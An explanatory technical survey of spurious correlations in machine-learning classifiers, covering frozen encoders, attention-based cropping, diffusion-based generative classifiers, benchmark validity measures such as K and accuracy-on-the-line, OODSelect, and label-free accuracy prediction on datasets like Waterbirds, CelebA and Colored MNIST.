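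Pretraining helps less on CelebA. A linear layer on the smallest DINOv2 encoder correctly classified 94.2% of all test faces but only 31.1% of the blond men. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the dataset did better on the blond men. Rammohan and colleagues do not report CelebA results for the larger encoders.

CLIP can also classify without a fitted final layer. It compares the image with a phrase for each label, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and picks the label whose phrase is closest. This involves no training on the dataset, so the model can't learn the correlation from it. OpenCLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still only 46.9%. Real waterbirds usually appear near water, so the image-text pairs it was trained on probably contain the same correlation. The phrases may also describe the task poorly, since even average accuracy was 73.5%.

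### Cropping out the background

Rammohan and colleagues found a way to keep much of an image's background from reaching a frozen encoder. A vision transformer divides an image into small patches, and its attention map gives the weight of each patch in the summary of the image.

1. A small DINOv2 model, ViT-S, computes an attention map of the image, scaled to 224 × 224 pixels.
2. The program selects the 64 × 64 square that contains the most attention, and then the best 32 × 32 square that does not overlap it. Together they cover about 10% of the image.
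3. It enlarges both squares to 224 × 224 pixels, and a large model, ViT-G, computes a representation of each.
4. A logistic regression predicts the label from the two representations together. It needs no group labels.

The method uses a small model in step 1 because small models locate the object better. On Waterbirds, ViT-S puts 82.0% of its attention inside the box around the bird, compared with 60.8% for ViT-G. The newer DINOv3 family has the same pattern, with 76.7% for its smallest model and 57.7% for one with 6.7 billion parameters. In the large DINOv2 models, attention is most accurate some layers before the last one and then shifts towards extra tokens that do not correspond to any part of the image.

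The next table compares worst-group accuracy on five datasets. Spawrious shows dog breeds in different places. In the cat and dog dataset, every training cat is indoors and every training dog is outdoors, and the test set reverses this. The eight-animal dataset has entirely different surroundings in training and test, so it mostly tests diversity shift. For this dataset, the table gives worst-class accuracy instead.

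| Dataset | ViT-G, whole image | ViT-G, cropped | ViT-G, whole image, balanced refit | OpenCLIP, phrases only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 77.7% | 79.9% | 89.9% | 82.0% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 52.4% | 64.6% | 73.9% | 82.1% |
| Waterbirds | 92.8% | 95.3% | 96.4% | 46.9% |
| Cats and dogs | 76.8% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 88.8% |
| Eight animals | 75.9% | 70.8% | 76.6% | 58.8% |

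Cropping helped on three of the five datasets, but the balanced refit beat it on four. The exception was the cats-and-dogs dataset. Its training set contains no outdoor cats or indoor dogs, so balancing could not remove the correlation, and the refit scored slightly below the ordinary final layer. No encoder or procedure is best on every dataset, and a score of 92.8% on Waterbirds does not mean that large encoders have solved the problem.

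The gain on Waterbirds may come partly from photographers' tendency to centre the bird. Cropping every image to its central 128 × 128 square, without an attention map, gave 94.9% with the same large encoder. Among the 58 test images with the bird furthest from the centre, a small-model version of the attention method classified 91.4% correctly, against 84.5% for central crops, so attention does help when the bird is off-centre.

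Cropping cannot help when the core and spurious features are in the same place, or when the attention map highlights the wrong one. On CelebA, the map concentrates on the face or lower body and often misses the hair. Accuracy on blond men fell to 23.3%, lower than with the whole image. Rammohan and colleagues trained a small add-on with about 3,000 parameters to redirect the attention, which raised accuracy to 66.1%, still 22 points below DFR with a ResNet-50. The two-crop method also needs about twice the computation of a single pass through ViT-G, and took 153 milliseconds per image instead of 54.

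### Classifying by modelling the whole image

All the classifiers so far predict the label from the image. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, reverse the direction. They train a model of what images look like for each label, $p(x \mid y)$, and choose the label that best explains the image, taking into account how common the label is:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \; p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$$

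For example, suppose that the labels are equally common, that the bird's shape and the background are independent given the label, and that 95% of backgrounds match the bird. Land is then 19 times as likely behind a landbird as behind a waterbird. If a bird pictured on land has a shape that is 1,000 times as likely for a waterbird as for a landbird, the evidence favours "waterbird" by 1,000 to 19, or about 53 to 1. The background affects the odds only as much as its reliability justifies.

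An ordinary classifier could learn the same rule. But once it classifies most training images correctly from the background, its loss is low and further training on those images changes it little. A generative classifier still has to model the bird, because it is trained to model the whole image. Li and colleagues tested this on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. The ordinary classifier's gradients soon shrank on comments that followed the correlation, while the generative classifier's gradients stayed about equally large on comments that followed it and comments that didn't.

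For text, $p(x \mid y)$ comes from a language model that reads a token for the label first and then predicts each word. The probability of the comment is the product of the probabilities of its words. For images, Li and colleagues use a diffusion model, a network $\epsilon_\theta$ that learns to estimate the noise $\epsilon$ in a corrupted image $x_t$. They approximate the log-probability, apart from a constant, by the negative average error:

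$$\log p(x \mid y) \approx -\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\Big[\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - \epsilon\big\|^2\Big]$$

The classifier adds noise to the image many times, uses the network to estimate the noise given each label, and picks the label with the smallest average error.

Li and colleagues compared this with ordinary training, Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure and label balancing. No method had group labels, even for tuning. Besides the familiar datasets, they used Camelyon, whose test tissue slides come from a new hospital, and FMoW, whose test satellite images come from later years than the training images. The table gives accuracy at the new hospital for Camelyon, in the worst region for FMoW, and in the worst group for the others. The last two columns give accuracy on data like the training data.

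| Dataset | Ordinary | Best of the other three | Generative | Ordinary, familiar data | Generative, familiar data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% | 88.8% | 96.8% |
| CelebA | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% | 92.4% | 91.2% |
| Camelyon | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% | 95.2% | 98.3% |
| FMoW | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% | 51.1% | 62.8% |
| CivilComments | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% | 90.6% | 79.8% |

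The generative classifier did best under every shift, but on CelebA it barely beat label balancing, and on CivilComments it lost almost 11 points of accuracy on familiar data. The Waterbirds result looks so strong mainly because all the classifiers started from random weights. A frozen DINOv2 encoder with an ordinary final layer reaches 92.8%, also without group labels.

Pretraining also contributed to the generative classifier's results. Its diffusion model works on compressed images, and the network that compresses them was trained on other data. When Li and colleagues replaced that network with a simple linear compression, accuracy on Waterbirds' worst group fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. On Camelyon, the same change raised accuracy from 90.8% to 93.8%, so pretraining does not explain the classifier's advantage in general.

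Model size does not explain the difference either. The diffusion model has 395 million parameters and a ResNet-50 has 26 million, but larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds. On CivilComments, Li and colleagues compared models with the same architecture and size. Predicting the label from the text gave 35.7% accuracy in the worst group, and adding the task of predicting the text without the label gave 35.4%. Predicting the text from the label gave 61.4%. Learning to predict the text did not help by itself, so the improvement comes from using the model of the data to make the decision.

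The diffusion classifier's main computational burden comes when it classifies images. With two labels and 100 noise samples for each, it runs its network 200 times per image, while an ordinary classifier runs once. With FMoW's 62 labels, it needs more than 6,000 runs, which Li and colleagues call impractically high. Training takes about three days on one GPU.

Generative classifiers can also be less accurate. Li and colleagues studied this using linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a simple generative method that treats the features for each label as normally distributed. In their example, the core feature is the label, 1 or −1, plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The spurious attribute is $B$ times the label in 90% of examples and $-B$ times the label in the rest. Many other inputs contain only noise. With unlimited data, one can calculate how much weight LDA gives each input.

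1. The core feature differs by 2 between the labels and has variance $\sigma^2$ within each. A typical value therefore adds $2/\sigma^2$ to the log-odds of the correct label.
2. The attribute's average is $0.8B$ for one label and $-0.8B$ for the other, and its variance within each is $0.36B^2$. It adds or subtracts 2 × 0.8/0.36 = 4.4, however large $B$ is.
3. If $\sigma = 0.15$, the core feature contributes 89 and easily outweighs the attribute. If $\sigma = 0.6$, it contributes only 5.6, and LDA gets 37% of the examples that break the correlation wrong.

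Logistic regression, the corresponding ordinary classifier, would give the attribute its correct weight of ln 9 = 2.2 and get only 16% of the examples that break the correlation wrong. LDA doubles the weight because it treats an attribute with two possible values as normally distributed. In Li and colleagues' simulations with limited data, the two methods were about equally accurate on familiar data at $\sigma = 0.15$, but LDA did much better on the examples that break the correlation. At $\sigma = 0.6$, LDA did worse on both. Logistic regression also did better when the irrelevant inputs varied little, because it then had less noise to overfit.

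## Whether the benchmarks measure reliance on a correlation

A method that does well on one dataset can do badly on another. Bell and colleagues examined published results for 22 methods in SubpopBench, a collection of datasets and training software that Yang and colleagues released in 2023. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which refits only the final layer on balanced data, had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but the second lowest on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in different surroundings. Across all the methods, scores on these two datasets were negatively correlated, while scores on Waterbirds and CelebA had only a mild positive correlation.

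The standard deviation between methods was 6.2 points on Waterbirds and 5.8 on NICO++, so the disagreement is not explained by methods scoring too close together to rank. Chance may explain part of the disagreement. NICO++ has 60 classes and six kinds of surroundings, which makes 360 groups, so the worst group is probably small. Bell and colleagues' own runs on NICO++ include scores of 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78%. These equal 15/45, 16/45 and 17/45, which would fit a worst group of 15 test images with scores averaged over three training runs. If so, one image changes a run's score by 6.7 points, more than the standard deviation between methods.

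The ranking of methods can also change when someone repeats the experiment. When Bell and colleagues reran the methods with SubpopBench's procedure, LISA, which trains on blends of pairs of examples, replaced DFR as the best method on Waterbirds.

### Three tests of a benchmark

A benchmark is a dataset together with a score for ranking methods, here worst-group accuracy. Bell and colleagues propose that a benchmark for spurious correlations should pass three tests:

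1. **ERM failure.** Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its accuracy between groups.
2. **Discriminative power.** Different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy between methods.
3. **Convergent validity.** The benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and agree less with dissimilar ones.

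Testing convergent validity requires knowing which benchmarks are similar. Bell and colleagues compare them by how much of the task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. This depends on how often the attribute and the label go together, how easily a network can recognise the attribute, and how hard the label is to learn. The mutual information between attribute and label reflects only the first of these, so it would be just as high for a network given Colored MNIST in greyscale, which cannot use colour.

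They therefore train one network in the ordinary way and another with weights that give every group equal influence. Their measure, $K$, compares how well the two explain the labels $Y$ of the images $X$ in the worst test group:

$$K = \log \frac{p(Y \mid X, \text{reweighted network})}{p(Y \mid X, \text{ordinary network})}$$

The published values look like averages per image. On that reading, if the ordinary network gave a blond man an 8% probability of being blond and the reweighted network gave him 87%, $K$ would be ln(0.87/0.08) = 2.39, the value published for CelebA.

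| Benchmark | K | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
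| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.1 | – | – |

The last column gives how much the correlation between two benchmarks' results falls for each unit of difference in $K$.

Bell and colleagues built two of these datasets to check the method. Citybirds puts the birds from Waterbirds on urban and rural backgrounds, and it has the same $K$ as Waterbirds. Animals vs. Plants has the same group sizes as Waterbirds, but its attribute is the continent where the photograph was taken. Its $K$ is much lower because the continent is hard to recognise. A linear classifier on a pretrained network's representations did no better than chance at telling Asia from Europe.

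ImageNetBG, a set of objects on varied backgrounds, fails all three tests. SubpopBench has no attribute labels for it, so the methods can balance only the classes. MNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail the test of convergent validity, but the result for MNLI is doubtful. Bell and colleagues point out that $K$ depends on the network and that one cannot compare values from an image network with values from a language model. Yet they score MNLI, a text dataset, by comparing it with all the other benchmarks, most of which are image datasets. GroupDRO also raised worst-group accuracy on MNLI by about ten points in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, so methods can make a difference there.

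The scores for Waterbirds and Citybirds may be too favourable, because each has a near copy with an identical $K$, and near copies are likely to agree whether or not either is a good test.

Researchers still use benchmarks with low values of $K$. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) tests a new method on Waterbirds, MetaShift and NICO++. According to Bell and colleagues' measurements, the correlation is a major source of difficulty only in Waterbirds, so a gain on the other two could come from better general object recognition.

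The values of $K$ also apply only to the networks used to compute them, a ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. With a ResNet-50, ERM fails on Waterbirds, as the test requires, but a linear layer on the largest DINOv2 encoder classifies 92.8% of the worst group correctly without group labels. A benchmark can therefore stop being a useful test as encoders improve.

### Which methods hold up

Four methods had high and stable worst-group accuracy across the benchmarks: GroupDRO, equal group weights, equal sampling of the groups, and CRT, which retrains the classifier on balanced data. All four give rare groups more influence, and all had group labels in this comparison.

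For a new dataset, Bell and colleagues suggest calculating $K$ and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest $K$. They tested this rule by treating each of eight datasets in turn as new. On five of them, it did at least as well as both GroupDRO and equal sampling. But its worst-group accuracy averaged 71.8% over all eight, compared with 72.3% for equal sampling and 71.5% for GroupDRO. Much of the shortfall against equal sampling comes from MetaShift, where the rule scored almost eight points lower. The benchmark with the closest $K$ to MetaShift's was Colored MNIST, and the two values are not very close.

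One of the eight was Dollar Street, a collection of household objects photographed around the world. Image classifiers do worse on photographs from non-Western regions, but Dollar Street's low $K$ suggests that spurious correlations are not the main reason. Bell and colleagues therefore question whether methods against spurious correlations are the right way to close this gap.

### When better models do better everywhere

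On many datasets with new test domains, ordinary training is hard to beat. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a related pattern in variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, in satellite images and in wildlife photographs. Models with higher accuracy on data like the training data also had higher accuracy on the new data. Formally, there are a slope $a$ and a small tolerance $\epsilon$ such that every model $f$ satisfies

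$$\Big|\Phi_N^{-1}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}}(f)\big) - a\,\Phi_N^{-1}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)\big)\Big| \leq \epsilon$$

The function $\Phi_N^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 98% into 2, so it stretches the scale near 100%. If $a$ is positive, the transformed accuracies lie close to a rising line.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that a dataset is the wrong test for spurious correlations if models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on new data. If a correlation helped on familiar data and hurt on new data, the models that relied on it most should break this trend. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) says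 that in a good test, the spurious correlation must reverse in the new data, or its signal must become weak enough relative to its noise.

A small example shows how weak the correlation has to become. Suppose the core feature is the label, 1 or −1, plus noise with variance 1, and the spurious feature is $\rho$ times the label plus noise with variance 1. In training $\rho = 1$, so the most accurate classifier adds the two features. Its accuracy on new data is $\Phi_N\big((1+\rho)/\sqrt{2}\big)$.

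| ρ in the new data | Classifier that adds both features | Core feature only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (as in training) | 92% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 89% | 84% |
| 0.41 | 84% | 84% |
| 0 | 76% | 84% |
| −1 | 50% | 84% |

At $\rho = 0.7$ the correlation has shifted, but the classifier that relies on the spurious feature still scores higher, so a test set of this kind would favour the behaviour it was meant to detect.

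Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues checked leading datasets and found that in most of them, models with higher accuracy on familiar domains also have higher accuracy on new ones. In a later paper, Salaudeen and different co-authors found that the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.89 for the wildlife cameras of Terra Incognita, 0.86 for a set of chest X-rays and 0.81 for PACS with sketches as the new domain. These results fit Ye and colleagues' estimates of large diversity shifts but almost no correlation shift in PACS and Terra Incognita. They also help explain why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found so little benefit from invariance methods on datasets like these.

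*Domain Generalization* (2025) gives another explanation for why ordinary training performs well. Most of the datasets contain images, and a single image classifier can usually do well in every domain. This cannot be the whole explanation, because such a classifier also exists for Waterbirds, and ordinary training often fails to find it.

In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), Koyejo describes a set of lung X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would do well on similar X-rays but could miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis. To expose this, the test set would have to contain many collapsed lungs without tubes. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that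 change correlations like this one.

A dataset can have a harmful shift and still produce a rising line if the models differ mainly in skill. In the example above, suppose two classifiers give the spurious feature half the weight of the core feature, but the second measures the core feature with a quarter of the noise variance. They score 91% and 98% on familiar data, and 67% and 76% when the correlation reverses. The second classifier does better on both, although relying on the spurious feature lowers the two classifiers' accuracy on the reversed data by 17 and 22 points. The line is informative only if the models differ enough in how much they rely on the correlation.

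### Subsets where better models do worse

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen and colleagues test whether the rising line in most datasets means that harmful correlation shifts are rare in practice. Their method, OODSelect, searches the new data for images on which models that are more accurate on the original data do worse.

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same training domains, and measure each one's accuracy on held-out familiar data.
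2. Record which of the new images each model classifies correctly.
3. Choose how many images, $S$, to select. Give each new image a selection weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise

$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}},\, \text{acc}^{s}_{\text{new}}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

4. Measure the correlation on the selected images again, using models that played no part in the selection.

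The table gives the largest subset they found for each dataset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | New images or comments | Largest subset | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
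| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the images and −0.60 over the subset of 55,000. Models had to decide whether an X-ray shows any medical finding, and those that were better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions (disorders of the lining around the lungs) or an enlarged central chest area. On PACS, the correlation was already about zero when the subset contained 60% of the images, but it became clearly negative only in very small subsets. The suggestion that harmful shifts are rare may therefore be right for PACS, but it is hard to defend for the X-rays.

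Salaudeen and colleagues compared OODSelect with other ways of choosing images. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The images that most models got wrong had a correlation near zero, so OODSelect does not simply pick hard images. Choosing the images furthest from the training data in CLIP's representation did not produce negative correlations either. The effect was weaker but still present when the models used for selection and for testing came from different families, such as ResNets and vision transformers.

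It is harder to tell what the selected images have in common. Medical records helped with the X-rays. "Other pleural" conditions were marked on 68% of the selected images and 61% of all the images, while the share without a finding hardly differed. For photographs, Salaudeen and colleagues had AI models write captions and propose differences, but they do not consider the resulting descriptions reliable. These included "extreme weather conditions" for both PACS and Terra Incognita, and X-ray images for VLCS, which contains ordinary photographs.

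A negative correlation can also arise without a spurious attribute. If an image has the wrong label, a weak model may predict that label by accident while a good model predicts the correct class, so the better model scores lower. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative. Wrong labels are a plausible explanation for 250 sketches in PACS, but less so for three quarters of the X-rays.

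The correlation also does not measure how much accuracy the better models lose. If one model is one point less accurate than another on 77% of the X-rays, it has to be more than 3.3 points more accurate on the remaining 23% to have a higher total. A small but consistent loss on the larger part would be enough to produce the negative correlation. For a hospital whose patients resemble that subset, even a small loss would mean that higher-ranked models tend to be less accurate.

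### Predicting accuracy without labels

Developers often have no labels for the data their model will be used on, so some methods try to estimate the model's accuracy from the unlabelled images alone. *ODP-Bench* compares ten such methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it reports the rank correlation between the predicted and true order of the models, which is 1 when the two orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The table includes four of the methods.

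| What the method uses | NICO++ | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of images classified with high confidence (ATC) | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Agreement between models | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.16 | −0.53 |
| Distance between predicted labels and earlier true labels (COT) | 0.84 | −0.96 | −0.92 | −0.79 |
| Separation of the predicted classes in the representation (Dispersion) | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
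| Average of all ten methods | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.04 | −0.25 |

The three datasets with a strong spurious correlation had the lowest averages of all 29. Yu, Li and colleagues, who built the benchmark, suggest that overconfidence is the reason. An ordinary network often classifies a blond man as "not blond" with high confidence, so a method that relies on confidence counts the mistake as correct.

For COT, the choice of test data is probably more important. *ODP-Bench* tests only on the worst group, so its CelebA test set contains only blond men. COT estimates a higher error when the predicted labels differ more from those in the validation data, where most people are not blond. A good model that labels 90% of the men blond would therefore get a higher estimated error than a bad one that labels 20% of them blond. This would reverse the ranking even if the network's confidence were perfectly accurate.

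Yu and colleagues also tested five methods on single classes of PACS. These test sets again have only one label each, but no strong spurious correlation. The average rank correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79. This supports their view that the correlation causes methods such as ATC and agreement to fail, but COT was not among the five. There is also less evidence than the total number of models suggests, because each of the three datasets has only 30 models, made up of five training runs for each of six combinations of network and pretraining.

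### Sampling error and labels in CelebA

CelebA has the highest $K$ and passes all three of Bell and colleagues' tests, but its worst group has only 180 test images. If a classifier is right about a share $p$ of blond men in general, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{180}}$$

This is 3.7 percentage points at 50% accuracy and 2.2 points at 90%. The worst group of Waterbirds has 642 test images, so the figures there are 2.0 and 1.2 points.

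Two methods tested on the same men share some of this error, so comparing them depends on the men they classify differently. If one method classifies 160 of the 180 men correctly (88.9%), another classifies 156 correctly (86.7%), and they disagree on twelve, then the first is right about eight of the twelve and the second about four. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 39% of the time. Many of the differences between leading methods on CelebA are no larger than this 2.2-point gap. Averaging over several training runs does not remove the error from testing on so few men, because every run uses the same 180. The spread between runs that papers usually report does not include this error.

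Mislabelled hair colour could add a further error. There is no sharp line between blond and light brown hair, and a small fraction of mistakes in a common group can make up a large share of a rare one. The test set has 7,535 men labelled as not blond. If annotators also labelled 15 dark-haired men as blond, which is about 0.2% of that number, then 15 of the 180 "blond" men are not blond, and a perfect classifier would score about 92% in this group. In training, the same error rate would put about 130 wrongly labelled men among the 1,387, and GroupDRO or equal group weights would greatly increase their influence. These rates are hypothetical, but they show that scores near 90% may already be close to the limit.

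Bell and colleagues also object to CelebA's gender attribute, which records how an annotator perceived each person and allows only two values. They argue that this reinforces views that can harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people. They say researchers should not use CelebA as a benchmark, although it does well on their own validity tests. CheXpert is not an obvious replacement, because its attributes are race and gender. Waterbirds avoids this objection and has a larger worst group, but its correlation is artificial.

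### What Colored MNIST can show

Colored MNIST has few of these problems. Its 10,000 test images keep the standard error below half a percentage point, and the exact accuracy of each rule is known. A method meant to remove reliance on colour has clearly failed if it scores 10% at test, as the colour rule does.

A good score is harder to interpret. Colour is simple and easy to remove, for instance by converting the images to grey, so success with colour is weak evidence that a method can handle an attribute such as the background of a photograph. Zhou and colleagues contrast the simple, strongly changing signals in Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds with the DomainBed datasets, where the changes can be subtle and involve many features.

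The name Colored MNIST also covers datasets of very different difficulty. In one of Zhou and colleagues' versions, ordinary training with 2,000 images reached 90.0% accuracy on the shifted data, three points below a network that saw grey digits. With 500 images, the gap was 13 points, so part of what looks like reliance on colour can disappear with more data. In Arjovsky and colleagues' original, ordinary training scored 17.1%, and the noisy labels limit even a perfect digit classifier to 75%.

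Label noise also makes $K$ a poor guide to how badly a model fails. In the two original training environments combined, colour agrees with the label on 85% of the images. For a test image whose colour disagrees with its label, the best ordinary prediction gives the correct label a probability of 35% if the shape is right and 6% if it is not. A network that ignores colour gives the correct label 75% and 25% in the same two cases. The average logarithm of the ratio between the colour-ignoring network's probability and the ordinary one is 0.96, close to the 0.80 that Bell and colleagues measured on their version. This is much lower than CelebA's value, even though ordinary training fails more severely here, because the noise prevents any network from being confident about the label.

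Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and the CelebA hair-colour task each have only one labelled spurious attribute. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) points out that real images usually contain several, and that a method which reduces reliance on one may increase reliance on another. In its UrbanCars dataset, the label correlates with both the background and a second object in the picture, so researchers can measure reliance on each.
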